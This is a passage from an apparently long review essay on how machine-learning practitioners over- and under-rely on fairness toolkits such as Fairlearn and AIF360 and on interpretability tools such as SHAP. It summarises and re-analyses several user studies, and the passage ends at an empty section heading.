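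Calculating the ratios also requires a right answer for every case. A hotel review is either genuine or fake, but people who agree on every figure in the hiring table may still disagree about whether the employer should change the model. Raees and Papangelis point out that most research on reliance has used tasks with a fixed correct answer and advice that people can only accept or reject. Twenty of the 22 experiments also recruited novices, who may behave differently from a data scientist working to a deadline.

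Leaving out the cases where person and tool agree creates another problem. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less. A reassuring fairness score may do much of its harm this way, by confirming what a team already believed about its model. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios would not measure any of that harm.

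Some parts of a toolkit resemble advice. AIF360's colour-coded charts are close to a verdict, and a mitigation method produces a new model that the user can adopt or reject. Whether the user should adopt the model still depends on what it is for and whom it affects.

It makes more sense to judge reliance by whether users draw valid conclusions from a tool's results. People who disagree about what fairness requires can still agree that a gap in selection rates does not show whether the labels are accurate. A researcher could show practitioners a set of correct results, each with a proposed conclusion, and count how often they accept the conclusions that follow and reject those that do not. This would keep the useful part of Schemmer and colleagues' method, which scores two kinds of mistake separately, without requiring the researcher to decide whether each model is fair.

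Under-reliance here means ignoring a toolkit's result, or never computing it, when using it would have improved the decision. Some cases are still hard to classify.

### The copier who happens to be right

A user copies the code from a toolkit's tutorial, as Deng and colleagues saw most of their participants do. The tutorial uses sex as the sensitive attribute and compares selection rates. By luck, this is the right comparison for the user's problem, and the user acts sensibly on the result.

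A user who runs a toolkit's metric without checking that it suits the problem is not over-relying on the toolkit if the metric happens to be the right one, because the result still supports the user's action. But the user would have run the same code if the problem had called for a comparison of error rates. From one successful outcome, an observer cannot tell whether the user chose the metric carefully. The observer would have to change the problem and see whether the user changed the code.

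Nobody has shown that tutorials suit nearly every problem, and a user who copies one without asking whether its metric fits will not find out when it doesn't. If tutorials did suit nearly every problem, copying them would be a good policy. The reasoning would be the same as in an older view that Schemmer and colleagues describe, which holds that a person who is right half the time should always rely on a machine that is right 99% of the time.

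### The expert who never reads the source code

A statistician who uses Fairlearn every week can be confident in it without over-trusting it, even if she has never looked at its code. Hardly anyone reads the source of all the software they use. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. The statistician's confidence has a similar basis, since other people use and test the library and she can recompute a selection rate by hand if a figure looks odd.

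High trust does not necessarily make people careless. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment that measured people's complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on the complacency scale caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%.

The statistician does need to understand the output. For instance, she should know that Fairlearn and AIF360 summarise error-rate gaps differently, which she can learn from the documentation. She would be relying on a toolkit too much if she trusted its effects because she trusted its code. For example, she can't tell from the source code whether a correctly programmed mitigation method will improve her model.

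### The user who turns the toolkit down

One respondent to Deng and colleagues' survey had trouble applying AIF360 to models that were not yes-or-no classifiers, such as regression models, which predict a quantity like income, and found little guidance on whether the toolkit suited such models. If a user in this position decides against AIF360, that may well be appropriate reliance, which includes setting aside a tool that does not fit. The decision will still appear as disuse in a count of who uses fairness toolkits. A user who forced the problem into a form that the toolkit supports might do worse.

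A user who gives up on AIF360 and then never compares the groups is under-relying on measurement, even if they had a good reason to avoid that tool. Comparing a regression model's average error between groups is simple, and Fairlearn can do it. To distinguish under-reliance from a reasonable decision not to use a toolkit, a researcher has to ask why people left it unused and what they did instead. Raees and Papangelis found that under-reliance has received less attention in experiments than over-reliance.

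### The user who does both

A manager at a bank checks a loan model with Fairlearn and finds nearly equal selection rates, so he tells his board that the bank's AI treats customers fairly. That claim also covers a chatbot that nobody has tested for insults or stereotypes, which are outside Fairlearn's intended scope. The same month, an analyst reports that the loan model rejects creditworthy applicants from one group twice as often as those from another. The manager ignores this gap because the model has "already passed", even though Fairlearn was built to find gaps of this kind.

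He over-relies on one metric and under-relies on another, so it would be misleading to say he trusts the toolkit too much or too little. A survey might record his trust as about right. He lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning trust that varies with what each part of a system can do. If the bank told him to trust Fairlearn less, he might stop making claims about the chatbot, but he would have even more reason to ignore the analyst.

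## What happened when practitioners used fairness toolkits

Most of the direct evidence on how practitioners use fairness toolkits comes from three small, early studies published between 2021 and 2023. Many participants copied example code, changed their problem to suit the software, or accepted a model because a few metrics looked good. But others were careful, and some of the mistakes had little to do with the toolkits.

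### Who took part

In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) asked 20 practitioners to make "critical decisions" in a simulated scenario using fairness toolkits, and surveyed and interviewed them about their reactions. The toolkits included Google's Fairness Indicators and the University of Chicago's Aequitas, according to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field. Deng and colleagues point out that participants reviewed results the researchers had selected and did not have to apply a toolkit to a real machine-learning task.

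Deng and colleagues watched people use the software. They recruited through their own contacts in industry, who passed the invitation on, and 11 of the 41 people who responded finished the study. All 11 had run into fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. On average, they had worked with machine learning for three years. Each got data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to help decide who should get extra tutoring. In a one-hour interview, they then spent about half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AIF360, chose one, and tried to use it on their model while thinking aloud. The researchers also ran an anonymous online survey, in which 56 practitioners completed at least one section but only 21 completed every section.

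For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners recruited in the spring of 2022. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AIF360, and each did one task. The other ten, who had no practical experience with fairness methods, did the same task, took a tutorial on one of the two toolkits, and then did a second task. This let the researchers compare the novices with the experienced users and with themselves before the tutorial.

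The first task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The second was to predict who would make heavy use of medical services, for an insurer that wanted to improve its pricing. Balayn and colleagues planted problems in both datasets. In the hospital data, they made patients' region correlate strongly with their race. In the insurance data, they removed weights mostly from women's records, so that discarding incomplete records would remove many of the women. Participants could describe what they would do instead of writing code, and the interviewers gave them ready-made code for it.

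None of the participants in these studies were working on their own projects, and their models affected no real patients or students. Deng's and Balayn's teams both recruited through personal networks, and Balayn's team also used the toolkits' chat channels, so their participants were probably more interested in fairness than most practitioners are. The studies could therefore underestimate how often people misuse toolkits. But they could just as easily overestimate it, because participants had unfamiliar data, a short interview and no colleagues to consult.

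### Mistakes that people brought with them

Nine of Deng and colleagues' 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute in the student data. One said that "the first thing is, of course, check the sex". Sex is a reasonable place to start, but participants mostly relied on rules of thumb and their own experience. A former teacher was suspicious of the columns for the parents' jobs, which someone who had never taught might have overlooked. The concern was that a teacher who knows that a child's parents are educated may judge the child differently.

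Seven participants then tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes. This fails when other columns carry the same information, and none of the seven considered whether any did. (The paper describes the seven as part of the nine, but its lists of participants don't quite match. One of the seven is missing from the list of nine, which includes a number that belonged to nobody in the study, probably because of a misprint.)

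These seven people's mistake came from their own beliefs about fairness, not from over-reliance on a toolkit. They made it while they were still exploring the data and deciding what to predict. A toolkit could have corrected them. If they had trained the model without the sex column but kept the column for comparison, Fairlearn would have shown them any gap that remained.

Balayn and colleagues' novices did not naturally think about fairness during the first task, before they had seen a toolkit. After the tutorial, they started to discuss whether their model's outputs might be unfair, how different fairness metrics trade off against each other and against accuracy, and what they could do about a gap. One said the tutorial had made them realise that "it's not only about the dataset, but there's bias everywhere". Another could imagine running a quick check and finding a problem they had not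 thought of.

This is the best evidence in the three studies that toolkits do some good, but it does not isolate the effect of the software. The tutorial explained both what algorithmic fairness is and how to calculate it. No comparison group did the second task after only the explanation, or after no tutorial. The interviewers had also spent the first task asking participants about their choices. When asked whether the toolkit had changed their perspective, one participant gave more credit to "this discussion altogether".

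Balayn and colleagues saw no sign that the toolkits affected, for better or worse, how practitioners thought about harms outside the model's outputs. Those harms raise questions such as whether an insurer should use this kind of prediction to set prices at all.

### Changing the problem to suit the toolkit

Seven of Deng and colleagues' participants first treated the tutoring task as a regression problem, which here could mean predicting a student's marks. Five of them switched to classification after realising that both toolkits supported it better. One chose the same type of classifier as Fairlearn's example notebook because it was "easier this way". Another said they would have picked classification from the start if they had known.

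Classification could be a reasonable choice, since deciding who should get tutoring is a yes-or-no decision. But switching from predicting marks to classifying students loses information. If the cut-off is 10 marks out of 20, students with predicted marks of 9 and 2 end up in the same category, which is a problem if the school has too few tutors for everyone below the line. The switch was also unnecessary for anyone who only wanted to measure a gap with Fairlearn. Only two of the 11 participants raised concerns about changing the problem because of the toolkit.

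Most participants copied their code from tutorials or documentation. Only one, a retailer's data scientist with an academic background in sociology, tried to reason through what a particular choice of metric or sensitive attribute would imply.

Practitioners who were careful about one decision were not always careful about the next. The sociologist, for example, was one of the seven who tried to fix the model by dropping sensitive attributes. So was a data science manager who had objected that the toolkit's functions should not determine the type of problem.

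Participants had only half an hour to learn two unfamiliar toolkits, which may explain some of the copying. Deng and colleagues raise this possibility, but when they asked, practitioners suggested that they would look for the quickest route at work too. Programmers often copy examples, but the groups and metric in a fairness tutorial may be wrong for the new problem.

### Trusting the result

Richardson and colleagues concluded that toolkits are "incredibly impactful on users' decision-making". That influence could be good, as when a practitioner rejects a model because of a real gap, or bad, as when one approves a model because of a reassuring chart. The finding shows that practitioners take the results seriously, which is necessary for both over-reliance and any benefit.

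Richardson and colleagues also thought that the toolkits presented results poorly. Aequitas, like AIF360, uses colours that come close to a verdict. *A Framework for Fairness* (Richardson and Gilbert, 2021) describes how Aequitas can colour each group according to whether it passes a set threshold for "fair" or "unfair". A user could easily act on the colour without knowing where the threshold came from.

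One of Deng and colleagues' participants was uneasy about Fairlearn because it was "doing something to the data" that they couldn't see. After seeing the charts in Fairlearn's dashboard, which was then part of the toolkit, they immediately felt more comfortable using Fairlearn. The dashboard compares a model's results between groups, but it does not explain how a mitigation method works. The participant may therefore have become more confident without learning much about what had worried them. Other participants had a better reason for liking the dashboard. They expected it to help them explain results to colleagues who don't write code.

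Balayn and colleagues came closest to measuring over-reliance. They counted how many participants took the toolkits at face value, which meant applying all the available metrics without considering what they meant or whether they were appropriate, and declaring a model satisfactory once certain metrics, often arbitrary ones, reached certain values. In total, 12 of the 30 did so. The 95% intervals in this table are a new calculation from their counts:

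| Experience with fairness | Participants | Took toolkit at face value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 (60%) | 31% to 83% |
| Some | 9 | 4 (44%) | 19% to 73% |
| Much | 11 | 2 (18%) | 5% to 48% |

The pattern is what one would expect if experience made people more critical, but the groups are too small to be sure. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the contrast between the top and bottom rows (also a new calculation). If experience made no difference, a contrast at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The p-value would be 0.03 if one more novice had taken the toolkit at face value, and 0.18 if one fewer had.

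A difference of one person is well within the uncertainty of the count, because the researchers had to judge from a conversation whether someone was thinking critically. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that seven of the ten inexperienced participants (70%) talked about looking at all the metrics without reflecting on their meaning. That is nearly the same behaviour, but the count is seven rather than six.

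It's also hard to sort people into those who take a toolkit at face value and those who don't. Balayn and colleagues illustrate the uncritical attitude with a participant who said, "if the toolkit correctly implements techniques, I have faith in it". In their supplementary material, the same participant warns against thinking "My metric is good, so my model is good" and is listed among those who would choose metrics by weighing the consequences of different errors. This participant sensibly trusted the code but not the conclusions people draw from it.

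The supplement also lists 11 participants who would look at every available metric. Four of them are on lists of people who would prioritize particular metrics depending on the case, too. Looking at every metric becomes a mistake if the user has no reason to prefer one over another when they conflict, or settles on whichever looks best.

The experienced participants may have differed from the novices from the beginning, since people already critical of fairness metrics may be more likely to enter and stay in this kind of work. Half of the 20 people with fairness experience had done research on the subject. One participant spoke of "our choices" when comparing a toolkit's design with AIF360's, so the sample may have included someone who worked on Fairlearn. Judging by the supplement, "much" experience seems to have meant two years or more, and only one person had more than three.

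The novices had first seen a toolkit earlier in the same interview, and Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that more time with the software might have changed the results. For instance, the novices never saw the warnings about harms in Fairlearn's documentation. But the experienced Fairlearn users, who had had the chance to read those warnings, did not think about harms noticeably differently from the experienced AIF360 users.

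Despite these problems, the study is probably the best direct evidence of over-reliance on fairness toolkits. Some participants called a model satisfactory on the basis of a few good metric values, which could not justify that conclusion because the researchers had planted flaws in the data. The study makes it very plausible that practitioners do the same at work, but it does not establish how often, and 40% would be a poor estimate for practitioners in general.

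### What made some people more critical

Many participants knew the danger of over-reliance. Of those with more fairness experience, 55% explicitly expressed concerns about the toolkits, for example that people would use metrics without knowing their definitions. One said that fairness "for many companies is just a small checkbox". Another thought the toolkits' greatest benefit was to make people realise that fairness has no five-step recipe. Because the same software apparently led some people to think about fairness and others to stop, Balayn and colleagues looked for differences between the people.

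How practitioners had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than how long they had worked on it. About half of those who had learned the metrics mainly through code looked at every metric without considering what each meant. All ten participants who had talked more with researchers (seven) or interdisciplinary teams (three) chose metrics according to the case. One participant's organisation had invited a Fairlearn developer to run workshops, and her message was that putting fairness into code achieves little if you don't understand what you are doing.

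Formal courses had mixed results. One practitioner who had studied ethics through practical cases identified several harms during the interview. Four others who had taken machine-learning ethics courses that introduced toolkits did not reflect on any harm. Five people are far too few to compare teaching methods, but the four practitioners' responses suggest that a course on toolkits can leave people no more critical than before.

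The popular and sound advice to put data quality first led a few participants to overlook that a model's design can also create unfairness. One novice used "bias" to mean the measurement noise of a particular blood-pressure machine, which is unrelated to how a model treats groups of people. A user with that idea of bias could easily misunderstand what a "bias metric" in AIF360 measures.

General experience with machine learning also seemed to help. Three practitioners who had never worked on fairness or heard of equalized odds compared the model's performance between groups of patients without being prompted. Some people with fairness training but little machine learning experience often failed to do this. Participants who had also trained in ethics, industrial design or sociology identified more of the relevant harms, as one might expect from the sociologist in Deng and colleagues' study.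 However, these are only a handful of people, and that sociologist also made one of the most common mistakes.

The interviewer's questions also had an effect. Participants who had not thought about the choice of metric began to do so when the interviewer described a specific case and explained what each option would mean. One remembered the interviewer's mention of proxies, columns that stand in for a sensitive attribute, and realised that protecting some variables "doesn't mean that you have removed completely that bias". Some of the uncritical behaviour was therefore probably due to inattention rather than firm belief in the toolkit. However, many participants could not think of any conceptual limitations of fairness metrics and mitigation methods when asked.

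Balayn and colleagues caution that a qualitative study can't identify causes with certainty and that these factors interact. Someone who has done research on fairness has usually also spent longer on the subject and discussed it with more people, and a sample of 30 is too small to separate these influences.

### Time and employers' incentives

Time pressure came up repeatedly in Deng and colleagues' study. One participant said that "there is always a time constraint in the real work". In the survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question (58%) agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution when they encountered a fairness problem. This suggests that many users will not read far past the first example. It does not mean that 58% would misuse a toolkit, since the fastest solution is sometimes a good one.

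Only five of the 31 respondents who answered (16%) said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. Fifteen said it had none, and 11 were not sure. Eleven said their employer would provide enough time and resources for a fairness concern, and ten said it would not. Twenty-two of 24 said demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness.

These percentages are rough. Even with a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% would run from about 39% to 76%, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers advertised the survey in online communities, some of them devoted to fairness in machine learning, and many people quit partway through. Deng and colleagues suspect that questions about workplace culture put some of them off. If so, people in difficult workplaces could be missing from the answers.

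In Balayn and colleagues' interviews, participants said that their organisations often set no requirements about harms when they commissioned a model. Two said that the decision to build one depended mainly on how much time or money it would save. Responsibility was often unclear, and practitioners who reported a problem usually left the final decision to whoever had ordered the model. Some set up fairness training or investigated their own projects without being told to. One participant had told a manager in a job interview that a music service should recommend songs worth listening to, and the manager dismissed this as idealistic because the company was all about revenue.

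A practitioner in such a company may understand a metric's limits and still report a good score without comment, because nobody has asked for more. To an outsider, this practitioner looks the same as one who takes the toolkit at face value. Researchers would have to watch people at work to tell the two apart, and none of the three studies did. Participants in Balayn and colleagues' study described their employers but were not working for them during the tasks.

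People also reacted differently to similar obstacles. Many participants who admitted they didn't know enough to deal with a harm decided to do nothing about it. Others said they would search research papers for a method. Some thought developers were responsible because only they understood the code, while others looked to managers or an ethics committee. Better incentives would probably help, but would not affect everyone equally.

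### What later research adds

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Deng and colleagues' tutoring task or Balayn and colleagues' face-value count. Several student theses at Delft University of Technology, where Balayn and colleagues worked, come from related work under the same supervisors, so they aren't independent confirmation. In 2025, *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* still described how practitioners use toolkits by summarising the interviews by Richardson's and Deng's teams and another study that interviewed 33 practitioners in ten teams about how they evaluate fairness.

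In *Practitioners and Bias in Machine Learning*, the closest recent work, Cinca, Costanza and Musolesi (2025) gave 22 practitioners with limited experience of bias a take-home task and exercises, and interviewed them. The participants had trouble applying definitions of fairness in practice, choosing metrics that depend on context, and balancing a model's performance against mitigation. Earlier studies found much the same difficulties in other groups, so they are less likely to be peculiar to one research team.

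However, Cinca and colleagues also describe participants relying on their personal perspectives over data-based metrics, which is almost the opposite of taking a toolkit at face value. This could be under-reliance if the metrics were sound and relevant, or good judgment if they were not. The participants found that mitigation techniques helped them identify biases in two datasets, but they could not remove bias entirely. They blamed this on models that reduce complicated processes to a few variables, which suggests they understood an important limit of the software.

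*From Expectation to Habit* (2024), a study of why practitioners adopt fairness toolkits, found that they perceive the tools as useful and effective. This is evidence of their confidence, but not of how well they use the tools. The paper advises organisations to help employees make a habit of using toolkits. That would help those who never measure fairness, but running the same check every week could also make people less likely to ask whether it is the right one.

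Experiments that compare tools come closer to testing cause and effect. In one, 54 students built models using Fairkit-learn, AIF360 or scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library. Fairkit-learn displays the best available trade-offs between fairness and model quality, and the students who used it produced models that balanced the two better than the other students' models did. The choice of software can therefore affect what people build. But the participants were students, Fairkit-learn's makers were testing their own product, and a student can score better on a fairness metric without understanding it. *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows* (Li and Toxtli-Hernández, 2026) reports a similar experiment, with 34 people, that added ethical prompts to a simplified model-building tool. Neither experiment was designed to count how often people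 draw conclusions that a correct fairness result does not support.

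## Why trust can exceed understanding: experiments with interpretability tools

The interviews with toolkit users had no comparison group without the software, so they could not show how the software affects people's confidence. There is better evidence on interpretability tools, a related kind of software that shows which inputs drive a model's predictions. Practitioners can use these tools in the same notebooks as Fairlearn or AIF360. Many people trust them without being able to explain the charts. In one experiment, practitioners with a tool got fewer answers right than those without one.

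### What the tools show

SHAP is a free Python package that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, using a method from game theory. Suppose a model gives the average person a 24% chance of earning a high income and gives one woman 50%. Given only her education, the estimate would be 34%, and given only her age, 30%. Education adds 10 percentage points if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted after age, for an average of 15. Age adds 6 points if it is counted first and 16 if it is counted second, for an average of 11. The two averages add up to the full 26-point difference. SHAP charts often show log-odds, a rescaled form of probability that is harder to read.

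A generalized additive model (GAM) has one curve for each input and adds up the values from the curves to make a prediction. It needs no separate explanation method, because anyone can look at the age curve, for example, to see how being 38 affects the prediction.

Both kinds of chart describe the model, including its faults. If the ages in the training data are wrong, the charts will correctly show what the model learned from them.

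### Planted faults that most people missed

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use these charts to find such faults. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems at work, then built those problems into a study using 1994 US census data. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, six using a GAM and five using SHAP.

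The researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless developer might do with missing values. The model's predictions therefore jumped at age 38. Only four of the 11 participants found this odd. One noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same job category. Three noticed that education appeared in two columns, which splits its importance between them and makes each look less important than it is. Three questioned the arbitrary ranges the researchers had used to group working hours.

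In total, participants made 11 of a possible 44 discoveries, even though the researchers asked about each affected column and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a discovery. Participants did better on two problems that didn't require reading a chart closely. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve it. On average, participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

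Most participants relied too heavily on the tools, a pattern Kaur and colleagues call misuse. One saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another compared average ages, got the same answer as SHAP and concluded, "All's good!" But the comparison used the same faulty data, so it could not have exposed the fault.

Two participants were instead reluctant to rely on the tool, which the researchers call disuse. One complained that it offered a visualization but no interpretation. The other could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores and stopped trusting it. This participant had also noticed that the charts used different scales, which many others missed, so some of the distrust was reasonable.

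With only 11 people, these counts are very rough. Four out of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 65%. Because nobody explored the data without a tool, we also can't tell from the study whether the charts caused the oversights. Without a chart, even fewer people might have noticed the problem with age 38.

### Scrambled charts and willingness to deploy

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists about the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

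People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so a chart alone did not satisfy them. But there was no significant difference in how reasonable people thought the explanations were, how often they mentioned suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. One participant wrote that the scrambled charts "help you infer reasonable things about the model". Over the whole survey, 18% rated the model low for deployment, 14% were neutral, and about two-thirds leaned towards deploying a model with planted faults.

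These ratings don't all reflect trust in the tool. Most people who gave high ratings cited intuition and past experience. They may have trusted their own judgment too much, and scrambling the charts would not change that. Others did treat the charts as a reason to deploy, without examining them critically.

Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the score on a chart of a single prediction represented, and only 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of chart. For each kind, about half did not understand the score at all, and many of them thought it was the model's prediction or the true label. Some expected the tools to check automatically for societal biases or unfair outcomes, which no interpretability tool could do.

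People who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). But the test questions were about things like the third most important input, which a person can read off a chart without knowing what the score means. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work easier. Five of the paper's six authors worked at Microsoft, where the GAM software came from, but they had registered the comparison before analysing the data.

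### Less time and fewer right answers

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) later added the missing comparison in an experiment that divided 119 practitioners among five conditions, with hypotheses registered beforehand. The control group got an ordinary model and had to add code for any explanation they wanted. Two groups got ready-made charts from a GAM or SHAP. The last two got interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let users change a person's details and see how the prediction changes.

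Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on the same kind of census data. One was about the model's prediction for a certain person. The right answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One wrong option was based on the large negative value at the start of the calculation, which stands out on the chart. Another was based on the person's never-married status, which fits a common assumption about income.

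| Software | People | Minutes | Right answers | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 25 | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

People with ready-made static charts took about a fifth of the control group's time and were 17 percentage points less accurate (reported in the paper as 17%). The researchers had hoped interactive tools would make people think harder and answer better. These tools required more effort than the static charts, but their users were no more accurate, and some found them stressful or burdensome.

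Kaur and colleagues explain the results with bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited time, information and mental capacity. People therefore often satisfice, or settle for an answer that is good enough, instead of comparing every option. A practitioner, for example, might accept the first explanation that fits the chart. This often works well, but it fails when the most obvious answer is wrong.

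The tool users did little better than chance. They got 42% of the questions right, and random guessing would get 40%, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct. They also chose a plausible-looking option about 60% of the time, which is what guessing would produce, since three of the five options were plausible. The researchers take the 60% figure as a sign of satisficing, but because guessing would produce the same figure, the reason for the poor scores is less clear than the scores themselves.

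The experiment's design caused some of the time difference, because writing code takes longer than looking at a chart. People in the control group could also see some of the charts by asking for hints, and they used about three of the five hints on average. So the experiment partly compared people who got the charts immediately with people who had to do some work first. The researchers think this work kept the control group engaged.

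The control group knew more than the people with tools, but it was less confident in its answers and less willing to use the model in the real world. This is the best evidence in these studies that a tool can increase confidence without increasing understanding. Across all participants, those with more right answers tended to be less confident, the opposite of the 2020 survey's result. The difference between the groups may explain some of this pattern. The 2024 questions also required reasoning about the model, whereas the earlier ones mostly tested whether people could read a chart.

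### Does experience help?

In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations and models were reasonable, but experience accounted for only roughly 3% of the variation in one rating and 7% in the other. One participant with two months' experience worried about the unusual predictions for people in their late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the scrambled charts.

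In the 2024 experiment, experience with machine learning or interpretability tools did not prevent satisficing. People who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that stood out on the chart, but they still used other shortcuts, such as answering from memories of similar datasets.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 experts and 11 novices use SHAP to explore data on who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The novices treated SHAP as the truth and studied its charts closely. The experts started with their own hypotheses, skimmed the charts and often wrote code to check things another way. Several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two saw that SHAP had revealed these problems.

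On average, the novices answered 80.9% of the ten questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, and the two groups were similarly confident. A gap of this size between such small groups could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated here from the published averages, runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 in the novices'. Everyone in the study was between 21 and 30, so even the "experts" were young.

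Naqvi and colleagues describe the novices as over-relying on SHAP. But the questions tested how well people could reason from a model's outputs and explanations, so studying the charts was a good strategy. It would have been a bad strategy if the data had contained a fault like the one at age 38.

In the 2020 and 2026 studies, more experienced people were more sceptical, but only the 2020 survey found them clearly more accurate. Their scepticism fits Balayn and colleagues' finding that experienced toolkit users were less likely to take results at face value. But scepticism can lead people to ignore a useful tool, as some of the experts did. The three studies aren't fully independent, because Harmanpreet Kaur worked on all of them.

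Naqvi and colleagues also found a problem with recruiting practitioners online. They advertised on Reddit and LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In video interviews, most of these people knew less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited through trusted networks. The 2024 experiment had also recruited through social media, though probably before such cheating was so easy. If unqualified people were more likely to abandon the difficult control task than the easier ones, the experiment would overstate the harm from the tools. The groups ended up nearly the same size, which makes this somewhat less likely.

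### How presentation changes the biases people find

The closest experiment to a test of fairness software is a small study of how to present its results. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (Law, Malik and colleagues, 2020), 16 people who train models reviewed two fictional companies' systems for rating employees, using a different version of a bias-detection tool for each company. Both versions compared error rates and other measures between groups such as Asian men and Hispanic women, and flagged 12 statistically significant differences. One version showed every measure and highlighted the flagged differences. The other listed only the flagged differences, and users had to click on a group to see the other measures.

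Participants chose which measures deserved further investigation. When they could see every measure, they chose an average of 2.25 that the tool had not flagged. That average fell to 0.56 when they saw only the list of flagged measures, although the researchers had told them how to find the others. This resembles the form of automation bias in which people overlook problems that a system has not flagged.

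Participants had good reasons for choosing unflagged measures. One thought that wrongly rating an employee as below standard was especially harmful. Another noticed that one group had few people in the training data. The tool's test for statistical significance could not account for such reasons.

People did not accept everything on the list. They chose about eight of its 12 flagged measures, compared with seven in the other version, and the difference was not significant. The experiment had no correct set of biases to find, so Law and colleagues could show that the list narrowed people's attention but not that it led to worse decisions. Participants were almost evenly split on which version they preferred, and some found the full display overwhelming.

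Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, ran larger experiments with more than 1,500 members of the public. Participants repeatedly chose between two investment models. For example, one might return 50% to both men and women, while the other returned 40% to men and 80% to women, a higher average. People chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when text described the returns and 34.8% when bar charts did. In a second experiment, which used fewer combinations of returns, they chose it slightly less often with text (41.0%) than with charts (42.7%). The researchers argue that the two experiments are not comparable, but the reversal makes it hard to recommend either format.

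In a third experiment, people chose between models using bar charts, sometimes with a warning that one model was unfair to a specific gender. Without a warning, they chose the fair model 38% of the time. A correct warning raised this to 54%. When the researchers put the warning on the fair model instead, only 25% chose it, even though the bars showed that it treated men and women equally.

Nobody in these experiments lost money or had to answer for a decision, and people who chose the unequal model did not necessarily misunderstand it, because it paid more on average. But the false warning changed people's choices even though the figures they saw stayed the same. Colour-coded verdicts in fairness toolkits could have a similar effect, at least on managers and others who don't know how the tool produces its verdicts.

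### Why people over-trust a tool

Some of the causes lie in the tool. Participants in the 2020 study were excited about the charts, and one said that SHAP was publicly available and so "must be doing something right". Another did not fully understand SHAP's scores but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason. Fairlearn and AIF360 both came from famous companies, which could inspire the same kind of trust, but this effect is a guess because none of these experiments varied the maker's name. The evidence for the effect of presentation is stronger, because changing the display changed what people did in several experiments.

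Limited attention explains why people who could have checked a result did not. It also fits the 2024 experiment, where tool users spent only a few minutes on the questions. But bounded rationality, as Kaur and colleagues use it, predicts little and is difficult to test because it can accommodate opposite results. They predicted that interactive tools would lead to slower and better answers. When users were instead quick and inaccurate, they attributed this to bounded rationality as well.

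A better test would vary the consequences of a mistake. Participants in the 2024 study got a $25 gift card regardless of their answers, and might have taken more care if the payment had depended on accuracy. Naqvi and colleagues cite earlier work in which over-reliance depended on the difficulty of the task, the clarity of the explanations and people's incentives. We would expect this if people check only as much as seems worth the effort.

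Workplace pressure can't be necessary for over-trust, since over-trust appeared in experiments where nobody had a manager waiting for the model. But pressure probably makes over-reliance worse. Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described having to justify fairness work in environments driven by deadlines, budgets and performance metrics. Toolkit users told Balayn and colleagues similar things about their employers.

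Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, who said that interpretability work helps build trust between data scientists and their colleagues as well as trust in models. A chart that persuades a sceptical manager is therefore useful to a data scientist even if neither of them fully understands it.

Pressure explains why people rely on a tool better than it explains why they trust it. A data scientist with a deadline may use a result they doubt, whereas the experiments found people who were confident and wrong. In practice, pressure and misplaced trust can easily combine, for example when a green chart makes a model look fine, checking the labels would take a week, and the manager wants the model by Friday.

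### How far the findings apply to fairness toolkits

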